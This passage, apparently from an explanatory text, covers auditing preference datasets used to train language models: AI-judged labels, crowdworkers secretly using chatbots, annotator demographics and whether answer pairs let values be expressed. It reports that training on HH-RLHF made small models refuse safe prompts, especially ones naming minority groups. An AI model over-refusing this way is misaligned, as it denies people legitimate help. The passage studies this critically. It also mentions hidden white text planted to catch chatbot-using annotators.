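Some of these questions are easier to answer when the judge is an AI. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large preference dataset whose labels came from a language model. The auditor has no workforce to trace, but needs the exact version of the judge, the judging prompt, the settings, and the order in which the answers appeared. With these, the auditor can rerun the judge on a sample and count how many labels stay the same. This is impossible with human annotators, who may have changed their minds or moved on. Rerunning an AI judge also becomes impossible once its developer withdraws that version, so the judge's original written outputs are worth archiving.

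Respect des fonds is most useful when developers combine datasets, which can make reward models more accurate. On benchmarks of human preferences, reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone beat comparable open models by more than 6.3 per cent in average accuracy. Adding other open preference datasets raised accuracy by a further 3.1 or 4.2 per cent, depending on which of UltraFeedback's scores the researchers used. But a finding about UltraFeedback's labels then covers only part of the model's training data.

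The 70 per cent preference for neutrality in the 2,000 pairs of answers about abortion could mislead if the labels came from different sources. Suppose an AI judge supplied 1,500 of the labels and favoured neutrality in 80 per cent of cases, while people supplied the other 500 and favoured it in 40 per cent. That would make 1,200 plus 200 neutral choices, or 70 per cent of the total, even though most of the human choices went against neutrality. Nobody could tell without a column that gives the source of each row.

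Such mixtures are common in fine-tuning data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections of instruction and alignment data, which contained 1,858 individual datasets. Experts chose the collections because they were widely used, so they aren't a random sample, and only part of the data is preference data. The researchers annotated each dataset's sources, licence and characteristics, partly by hand, and released a tool that summarizes the provenance of whichever datasets a user selects. These help an auditor identify the datasets in a collection, but they are less help in finding out what happened inside each dataset, such as whether a label was reversed or a tie discarded. That usually takes the kind of reading that HH-RLHF required.

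### When annotators use AI themselves

Human and AI labels are also becoming harder to tell apart, sometimes because developers deliberately mix the two. In PrivacyAlign, annotators first recorded which of two responses they preferred and why. They then saw an AI-generated comparison of the personal details in each response and could revise their answers. The developers wanted to catch oversights without influencing the first judgment. An auditor interested in the annotators' values would want both the first and final labels, since an annotator who revised an answer might have been correcting a misreading or deferring to the AI.

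Undisclosed use is harder to deal with. In the preference task in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators compared two AI-written research plans, and the researchers caught one annotator using a language model during the pilot. They then added warnings to the instructions, along with white text that a person wouldn't notice but a chatbot would read if the annotator pasted in the task.

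One case is little evidence of how often this happens. The best recent measurements come from surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They looked for people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 41 of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as suspected chatbot users. Nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot, and the samples are small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

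Across all survey versions that allowed copying and pasting, the flagged participants were also more comfortable than the others with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether chatbots had supplied these multiple-choice answers or the participants had clicked without reading. Either way, the answers wouldn't be good evidence of what the participants valued.

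Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none were flagged, but only four had been flagged in the original group, so this could easily be luck. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 per cent of participants of using AI, and 29.4 per cent gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

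Researchers sometimes keep crowdsourced answers that they suspect a language model wrote. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a language model. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but about six reported keeping them without special treatment. The number of affected studies may be higher, because the most experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed the problem.

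These rates don't apply directly to preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes one click, and a worker in a hurry can click at random faster than a chatbot can process the task. Annotators are probably most tempted to use a chatbot when they must also justify their choices in writing, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Browser agents, which can fill in a form without copying and pasting, weren't widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, so the same methods might miss more AI use today.

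It therefore helps to know the date and platform of each batch, even when the developer describes the dataset as entirely human. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data for HH-RLHF, but this was before ChatGPT existed, so the 2025 figures are no reason to doubt their labels. For a batch collected on the same platform in 2025, an auditor should ask what the developer told workers about using AI, how it checked for AI use, and what it did with the labels it suspected. If AI produced some of the labels, the dataset contains judgments from a model whose version and instructions nobody recorded.

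## Establishing who the annotators were

Once an auditor knows which labels came from people, the next step is to find out who those people were. A claim that a dataset reflects the views of adults in Ireland fails if nobody in Ireland worked on it, and is hardly stronger if three people in Dublin supplied most of the labels. Developers who publish anything about their annotators usually put it in a paragraph or table near the end of a paper, and it is easy to misread.

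Some papers have no demographic data on their own annotators. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reports that its researchers didn't collect any from their Mechanical Turk workers. It instead cites averages for the whole platform from 2018, when 75 per cent of workers were in the United States and 16 per cent in India. Those figures describe the platform's workforce seven years before the paper came out, so they are weak evidence about the workers who annotated this dataset.

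### What developers published about four datasets

InstructGPT and HH-RLHF date from 2022. The other two datasets in the table, PRISM and Community Alignment, are more recent, and their developers set out to study how preferences vary between people. PRISM comes from a team led by Oxford researchers, and Community Alignment comes from Meta.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
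|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | Total not stated; 28 regular ("select") and 115 general workers answered a survey | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Ten nationalities among those who answered | United States | 75 countries of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Aged 25–44: 82% of select workers, 59% of general workers | UK and US samples roughly follow the census | Balanced in a subset of 2,215 people |
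| Gender | 50% male, 44% female | Select: 54% male, 46% female. General: 47% male, 52% female | As for age | As for age |
| Education | 89% had a degree | 71% of select and 64% of general workers had a degree | More educated than the public | Pay rates varied with education |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Prolific | A data-labelling platform |
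| Can an outsider join the details to labels? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The InstructGPT percentages come from a voluntary, anonymous survey, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in an appendix. Fourteen of the 19 people who replied were under 35. About 21 others didn't reply, so the share of the whole team under 35 could be from 35 per cent, if all the people who didn't reply were 35 or older, to 88 per cent, if all were under 35.

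The nationality figures fit four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, but ten respondents (53 per cent) gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Bangladesh is in South Asia, which isn't among the published categories, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest one. Chalkidis later reported the 53 per cent as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia, although the table doesn't show where anyone lived. An auditor should check the original table and, if possible, the original question.

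OpenAI also explained that it couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. It asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and considered their answers when selecting the team. This may have widened the team's knowledge, but people can recognise an insult to a group without belonging to it or sharing its views.

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues surveyed two groups of workers. The select group, about 30 people, regularly received high-priority tasks. The general group worked less regularly and mainly did red-teaming. Of those who replied, 18 of the 115 general workers and none of the 28 select workers were 55 or older. Across both groups, 13 per cent of respondents were in that age group, but this probably overstates their share of the labels, and the helpfulness comparisons may contain almost no labels from them.

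Later papers have each used one of the two columns. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, lists 115 unique annotators for HH-RLHF, but that counts only the general workers who replied. Chalkidis describes the workers as 68 per cent White, which is the figure for the select workers; among the general workers it was 82 per cent.

Anthropic's survey was anonymous too, so nobody can link either company's survey answers to individual labels. PRISM and Community Alignment make this link possible because they release each label with a lasting pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it.

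An auditor can't work out who the annotators were from the number of annotators per record. Three to five people graded each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, but judging by that figure alone, the whole workforce could have been five people or many thousands.

### The different head counts for Community Alignment

The 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset came from 3,603 annotators, whom Meta hired through a data-labelling platform. A figure of about 3,000 most likely refers to the same annotators, either rounded down or from an earlier count. The paper's abstract also mentions 15,000 people, who are easy to mistake for the annotators but took part in a separate survey and were recruited by the polling company YouGov.

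The difference matters because the stronger claim about representation applies to the survey participants. YouGov's participants were nationally representative of five countries by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. From the dataset's annotators, Meta could construct a subset of 2,215 people balanced only by age, gender and ethnicity. Its researchers deliberately avoid calling this subset representative, because it matches the population on fewer characteristics than the survey sample does.

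The two groups also did different work. Each survey participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express particular values. The dataset's annotators held conversations of two to four turns, starting from either a set prompt or one of their own, and chose among four answers at each turn. Meta trained them, tested their attention and checked the explanations they wrote for 44 per cent of their choices. It paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so an auditor can see how much individuals disagree about the same answers.

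### How PRISM links ratings to people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes the most detailed public attempt to record who gave each judgment. The researchers collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Participants took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour.

The team recruited English speakers on Prolific, using a different method for the United Kingdom and the United States. In those two countries, it asked the platform for samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific could guarantee this only with at least 300 people per country. The samples were still somewhat skewed, and the team could only partly correct for this. *Cultivating Pluralism* reports 473 people in the resulting balanced subset, less than a third of everyone in PRISM.

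Prolific's workforce is concentrated in Europe and North America, and a few countries have far more workers than others on the same continent. An open invitation would have drawn mostly people from those places, so the team ran 33 separate national studies. It set quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of slots, and balanced each study by gender where it could. A few participants turned out to have been born in, or to live in, a country other than the one on their Prolific profile.

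Participants began with a survey in five parts:

- how familiar they were with language models, and how they used them
- instructions, in their own words, for how an AI model should behave
- ratings of how much various qualities of a model mattered to them
- a short description of their own values and beliefs
- demographic details, with ethnicity and religion in their own words

In the third part, most participants agreed that qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect participants' own values, and the average score was 54, which is awkward for anyone who wants to align models with values.

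Each participant then had six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were supposed to be about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message and received up to four answers of no more than about 50 words, each from a different model in a pool of 21. They then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100, but hid the number so that it wouldn't influence later ratings.

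The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each further turn, and participants rated those too. Afterwards, they scored their favourite model on the same qualities as in the survey, said how much each quality had influenced their choice, and commented on the whole conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

The slider shows how much better someone thought one answer was, which a simple choice does not. An auditor can turn the scores into rankings but can't recover the scores from rankings alone. But sliders take more thought, and people use them differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

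Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what a good answer looks like, so a PRISM rating is more likely than an InstructGPT label to reflect the rater's own standard. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile, so an auditor could check whether religious and non-religious participants rated answers about abortion differently. However, profiles this detailed also carry a privacy risk.

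In one experiment, the team used the dataset to test whether it matters who chooses the model. They took the model that each group of participants rated highest on average and measured how well it suited other people. A hundred men from the US sample tended to choose less well for the whole sample than a hundred people drawn from all of it. A hundred white participants did at least as well for the whole sample on average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which is a reason not to judge a pool by the average outcome alone.

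No choice came close to pleasing everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of ranking first against three others. The experiment was about choosing among finished models, so it doesn't show that training on a skewed pool would have the same effect.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that all of them speak English. The census samples worsen the geographic skew by adding weight to two countries that AI research already over-represents.

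### What companies disclose about their annotators

PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets. To find out what companies reveal about the preference data behind their own models, Chalkidis put ten questions to the public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen:

1. What objectives should the model align with?
2. Who decided on them?
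3. Which takes priority when they conflict?
4. How does the annotation process work?
5. How did the company hire, select and prepare annotators?
6. How did it choose the prompts?
7. Did it filter the preference data?
8. How much preference data did it collect?
9. How did it use the data in training?
10. Did it publish the data?

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information by the standards of open science). Answers to the fourth question generally scored higher than answers to the fifth. Companies mostly explained the task they gave annotators, but gave few details about how they selected and trained the annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data.

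For Llama 2, for example, Meta explained that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-level scale. It reported about 1.4 million comparisons, but didn't report how many people made them or anything about their demographics.

Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on Gemini, but Chalkidis couldn't tell whether these included preference data. There was no information on hiring for Gemma or Qwen. Anthropic wrote in its documents on Claude 3 and 4 that data work platforms engage and manage its workers. Only the 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic contained a demographic breakdown.

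The grades are one researcher's judgments and cover documents available by September 2025. Low grades for recent models may have more than one cause. Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but also notes that companies have moved towards data generated by AI. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. A company that used few human labels would have less to report about the people behind them, but it could still disclose that it used few.

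### When a few people supply most of the labels

Even an accurate head count can mislead, because training gives each label the same weight, not each person. Someone who labels 5,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of someone who labels 50. The effective pool size allows for this:

effective pool size = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the first annotator's share of all the labels, p₂ is the second's, and so on for all n annotators. If everyone contributes equally, the result equals the number of annotators. With four people who each supply a quarter of the labels, the squares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and 1 / 0.25 = 4. If one of the four supplies 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the result is 1.06, so the dataset is almost entirely one person's work.

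In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 annotators, 20 people supply 80 per cent of the labels and the other 980 supply the rest, with the labels split equally within each group.

| Group | Share per person | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 frequent annotators | 4% | 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 |
| 980 occasional annotators | About 0.0204% | 980 × 0.000204² ≈ 0.00004 |

The sum of squares is about 0.03204, which gives an effective size of about 31. This sum is also the chance that two labels picked at random came from the same person. That chance is about one in 31 here, but it would be one in 1,000 if the annotators had shared the work equally.

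This affects what an auditor can infer from the labels about a wider population. Suppose each annotator consistently favours either neutral or committed answers. With 1,000 equal contributors drawn at random from Irish adults, the usual margin of error on the share who favour neutrality is about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 31, it is about 18 points, which is too wide to test a claim about that share to within 10 points.

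HH-RLHF looks much like the invented pool. Bai and colleagues wrote that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80 per cent of their data. If that held for the finished dataset, the effective pool size was at most about 31, however many others took part. It would be lower if the 20 contributed unequally, as they probably did. But the statement seems to come from the period when Anthropic was choosing its select workers, so the final shares may differ.

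Another detail in the same paper suggests a similar or smaller number. About half of the 30 or so select workers came from Mechanical Turk, and they usually produced 80 to 85 per cent of the select group's comparisons in a given week. That implies an effective size of no more than about 22 for the group's weekly output. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which rewarded quick conversations, and the Upwork workers by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers also tended to take on more work.

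*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a milder version of the same pattern. Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States to attack its models, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The effective size of this pool was therefore at most about 77.

These figures are upper bounds, because neither paper gives each person's share. Anyone can calculate the exact figure for PRISM and Community Alignment by counting the labels under each identifier. The published summaries suggest that contributions were much more even. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and the mean was about 65. If a few annotators had made far more comparisons than the rest, the mean would be well above the median.

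It also helps to calculate the effective size separately for the records that a claim concerns, because a dataset with hundreds of equal contributors may have only a dozen people behind its labels on abortion. The formula also doesn't account for how similar the annotators' views are, even though 31 annotators who think alike add less information than 31 who don't.

### Comparing a pool with a population

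The auditor names the target population, finds a census or survey that uses the same categories, and compares its percentages with those of the annotators. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* does this for its American workers. Of these, 79 per cent were White, compared with 75.8 per cent in the census, and 66 per cent had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9 per cent.

Of those gaps, only the 33-point gap in education clearly needs explaining, because it is too large to put down to chance. The 3-point gap in the share who were White could easily be chance. If all 324 workers had answered and were a random sample of the US population, that share would typically differ from the true figure by 2 or 3 points.

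The auditor should then repeat the comparison using each group's share of the labels instead of its share of the annotators. For example, a pool of annotators could match the age distribution of Irish adults exactly, yet younger annotators could have produced most of the labels.

| Age | Share of adults | Share of annotators | Share of labels | Labels favouring a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
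| 18–34 | 28% | 28% | 70% | 75% |
| 35–54 | 37% | 37% | 22% | 60% |
| 55 and over | 35% | 35% | 8% | 45% |

In the full dataset, 69 per cent of labels favour neutrality. If each age group's labels were weighted by its share of the adult population, the figure would be 59 per cent. A developer could truthfully say that its annotators matched the country by age, even though the dataset would overstate the preference for neutrality by ten percentage points.

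An auditor with annotator-level data can correct for this by weighting the labels. Each label from the oldest group would count 35/8 (about 4.4) times, and each from the youngest 28/70 (0.4) times. This works less well if very few people supplied the scarce labels. If the oldest group's labels all came from three annotators, weighting would make those three represent over a third of the country's adults.

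Unequal shares can also hide problems in a trained model. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small Llama model with DPO on PRISM, and another on the English part of Community Alignment. They measured how much more probable each model made preferred answers than rejected ones. For both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller than average for education groups that supplied few comparisons. Those groups barely affected the average over all comparisons, so it concealed the shortfall. The tests used only 425 examples per dataset, so the results for the smallest groups are rough.

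### What demographic matching leaves out

A pool of annotators can match a country's population in age, gender and ethnicity and still differ from it in their values. One reason is self-selection. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults in every demographic group enjoy arguing with chatbots, and that they are four times as likely as other people to sign up as annotators. They will make up about 63 per cent of the pool. Adjusting the numbers of men and women, or young and old, won't change this, because the enthusiasts are over-represented to the same extent in every group.

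Annotators' experience of AI is one characteristic that might matter. When PRISM surveyed its participants in late 2023, 84 per cent had used a language model, either directly or inside another product, and only 10 per cent were not familiar with them at all. PRISM's British and American census samples had quotas for age, ethnicity and gender but not for experience of AI, so an auditor can't assume that they matched the public in that respect.

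Paid platform work also selects for people who find the rate worth their time, so £9 an hour will attract a different group from $90. Over time, workers learn what clients reward. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' incentives during the task may differ from those of the wider population.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their results depended on the particular contractors they had hired as annotators. They hired a second group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 model about as strongly as the original annotators did. The researchers also divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the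 fifth group 69.6 per cent.

This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but much weaker evidence about the public. The second group came from the same two vendors, so its members shared whatever leads people to take this kind of work. The comparison with GPT-3 also depended largely on whether a model followed instructions at all, which people with very different values could agree on.

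People in the same demographic group still disagree. Meta's YouGov survey measured this with two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing individual autonomy. The researchers placed each participant on both scales according to the answers they chose. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four possible combinations, such as secular and security-minded.

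A quota of 500 Brazilians could be filled with mostly secular or mostly traditional people, and the demographic table would look the same. Developers could check for this by asking their annotators a few questions from the World Values Survey and comparing the answers with the national results. An auditor can ask these questions afterwards only if the developer can still reach the annotators and link their answers to their labels.

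## Checking what the prompts and answers allowed annotators to choose

Annotators can choose only between the answers they see. If both answers to every question took the same view of family life, the choices of even a representative sample of Irish adults would reveal nothing about Irish views on it. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preference" for a quality on which paired answers differ, because a choice between the answers can then reveal a preference about that quality. An auditor can look for measurable preferences without reading the labels.

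Suppose a user's widowed mother wants to move in, and the user asks a chatbot what to do.

| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | What a label could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secular | List the costs and benefits and decide as a household | See a family counsellor before you decide | Whether the annotator prefers self-help or professional help |
| One secular, one traditional | List the costs and benefits and decide as a household | Caring for a parent is a duty, so make room for her and ask your priest for support | Whether the annotator prefers a secular or a traditional answer |

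If every pair about family life is like the first, more labels or more varied annotators won't help.

The difference also has to occur within a pair. If half the questions about family life have two secular answers and the other half have two traditional ones, both kinds of answer are common, but no annotator ever chose between them. A model couldn't learn the preference either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The presence of thousands of religious answers therefore doesn't show that the dataset can be used to measure a preference for them.

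### What annotators could choose in HH-RLHF

The red-teaming part of HH-RLHF is supposed to show which replies people consider harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues checked how often the preferred reply was harmless. They developed three categories from an initial 400 conversations, then classified a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in this part of the dataset.

| Category | What the preferred reply does | Share |
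|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Avoids harm only because the model fails, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the harmful request, or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of another killing as well. Both replies go along with the framing, so an annotator who objected to framing anybody had no way to show it by choosing between them.

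Because so few of the replies are acceptable, the dataset also contains little evidence about how people want a model to refuse. A worker who prefers gibberish to a racist joke has shown that they dislike the joke, but not whether they would prefer a short refusal or an explanation of why the joke is hurtful.

With a sample this large, chance could shift these percentages by only a point or two. The bigger uncertainty is in the classification, because the researchers did it themselves and classified each conversation only once. When they classified 400 conversations a second time, the totals for each category were similar, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.50. Given those totals, the two rounds must have agreed on about 70 per cent of conversations. (The published totals for one round add up to 413, so at least one of them is wrong.)

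Chehbouni and colleagues write that workers chose the harmful replies because the alternatives were worse. But they categorized each record by its preferred reply alone, so this explanation is partly an inference from the workers' task. It can't be true of every record, since *First-Order In-Context Shapley* found safe refusals among the rejected replies. An auditor who wants to know what choice the workers had should classify both replies.

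The prompts vary widely too. Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort them into ten topics, including violence, drugs, theft and privacy. One topic was "irrelevant", and some workers' attempts to provoke harm were as mild as asking what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each prompt is, so a comparison about soup counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

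The researchers also searched the prompts for 50 terms for people's identities. "Old", "young" and "American" were relatively more common in the helpfulness part, where people talk about cooking, history and holidays. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming part, among slurs and questions about crime. Annotators therefore had relatively few chances to choose a good answer to an ordinary question that mentioned Muslims or Jews.

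These limitations also affect research outside safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's original paper, and fewer than half were about safety. Most either used the dataset to test methods for training on human preferences in general or cited the paper as background.

### What three models learned from it

Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether the uneven prompts affect a trained model by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the preferred replies and then applying DPO. They picked these older models because none had been through extensive safety training, so any new caution would probably come from HH-RLHF.

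They did this with the helpfulness part of the data alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded every comparison whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms. The filter removed 6,724 of the 160,800 training comparisons, about 4 per cent.

They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "terminate" in a question about how to end a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

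| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

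Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, as Anthropic intended, but also many safe ones. Some of the refusals resembled the failed replies that workers had preferred. When asked about terminating a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question.

In a further test, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each identity term into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent of those with "Hispanic", compared with 30 per cent for "young" and 20 per cent for "older". Training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. The researchers suggest that models trained on the full dataset came to associate some groups with harm.

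That explanation is plausible, but filtering also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe requests, so some of the change may be a general decline in refusals. Pythia even refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering. Removing the same number of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons at random would be a useful control, to see whether refusals fall as much.

The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counts confused replies as refusals and misses refusals worded in unexpected ways. The models are also tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The experiment is better evidence that the subjects of the prompts can affect a model in ways no annotator chose.

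### Whether the answers cover what people prefer

The models that wrote HH-RLHF's replies often failed to produce a sensible answer. Later models rarely fail this way, but their fluent answers can still all express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this by comparing the preferences of YouGov's 15,000 participants with the answers of 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025.

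Meta's researchers gave the models the survey's everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and let them answer freely instead of choosing among prepared answers. GPT-4o then classified each answer as more secular or more traditional than the balanced answer the participants had seen, and did the same for the scale from security to autonomy. On a set of answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, its classifications matched theirs 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the scale and the language.

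People in all five countries spread widely across both scales, but nearly all the models clustered at the secular and autonomy-minded ends when they wrote in English. Fifty-nine per cent of people scored lower than every model on at least one scale. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and security-minded answers.

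Annotators for preference datasets usually see at most four answers to a prompt, so the values they can choose depend on which answers they are shown. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 per cent included a security-minded one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied.

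The researchers got much better results by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming either scale. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded one to 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

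#### What a model can learn from more varied answers

The researchers then tested whether the added variety would help a model learn a preference. They needed annotators whose values they already knew, so they used GPT-4o to simulate them. For one dataset it always picked the most traditional answer, for another the most secular, and so on. The prompts came from PRISM and the answers from one of three sources.

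The researchers trained a model on each dataset, then used GPT-4o to measure how often the trained model's answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50 per cent means that training had no effect. The table shows results for a small Llama model trained with DPO.

| Value the labels favoured | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | Deliberately diverse answers from one model |
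|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Autonomy | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers tried 32 combinations of value, method and model, and the deliberately diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of them. Answers from one model asked for variety were more useful than answers from 21 models without that request. But the researchers overstate their case when they write that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, since results of 56 and 62 per cent show that the model learned a little.

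Because GPT-4o supplied the labels, the experiment shows which preferences the answers could have revealed, not which ones PRISM's participants held. GPT-4o also scored the trained models, so a model that learned some of its labeling mistakes could be scored as correct. This matters less when comparing the three sources, since GPT-4o assessed them all.

Participants in the survey could also choose an ordinary answer from a Llama model. They did so 35 per cent of the time in India and 61 per cent in the United States, with other countries in between. The main analysis leaves those choices out. Many people may have been content with the ordinary answer, or liked something about it unrelated to values. The two scales separate countries in the World Values Survey but did little to separate them here. An auditor shouldn't assume that a scale built on questions about God and national pride will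 also separate countries when the prompt is about a wedding toast.

Meta deliberately used diverse answers for Community Alignment, and this shows in the finished dataset. Its annotators received the same instruction as PRISM's participants, to talk about something that reflected their values. Movva and colleagues compared the two datasets automatically and found that PRISM's answers differ from one another mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

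### Whether the prompts raise the subject

Varied answers are little help in testing a claim if the prompts never raise the subject. When Meta generated Community Alignment's shared prompts, it told the model to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but few people will have judged the same answers about them. The shared prompts, which are the best part of the dataset for studying disagreement, therefore probably contain little about abortion.

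In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured cultural content in datasets from several stages of training. They had a language model tag 5.6 million items, based on whole documents for pretraining data (the first stage of training) and on users' prompts for the rest.

| Dataset | What it contains | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65% |
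| Dolci Instruct | Examples for fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences from an AI judge | 18% |
| PRISM | Preferences from people | 50% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 24% |

The evidence better supports a large drop after pretraining than the consistent decline from stage to stage that Sahu and colleagues describe, because UltraFeedback's share is higher than Dolci's. The drop occurs mostly because later datasets concentrate on subjects such as mathematics and code. PRISM is an exception, as expected, since it asked people to discuss their values.

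Coverage of places is also uneven. Of the 50 places that appear most often in CulturaX's cultural content, only one is in Africa and only one is in South America. Adding languages increased the number of places covered but did little to raise the overall share of cultural content.

These figures are only a rough guide to whether a dataset can measure cultural values. The tags also cover food, holidays and translation, and most of the cultural items concerned knowledge or general references. A request to translate a sentence into Brazilian Portuguese counts as cultural, but the answers may differ only in accuracy. Conversely, Meta's survey shows that an everyday prompt with no obvious cultural content can have answers that express very different values.

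The tagging is uncertain too. In English, the model's culture tags had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 against the majority of human reviewers (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). In other languages, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The reviewers didn't agree much with one another either. For a claim about Irish adults, counting the prompts on subjects that divide people in Ireland would be more useful than counting the prompts that mention the country.

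### Counting the pairs that differ

An auditor can check whether a dataset could support a representation claim in five steps:

1. List the value dimensions in the claim and describe what an answer at each end looks like. For family life, a traditional answer might appeal to duty or religion, and a secular one to individual choice.
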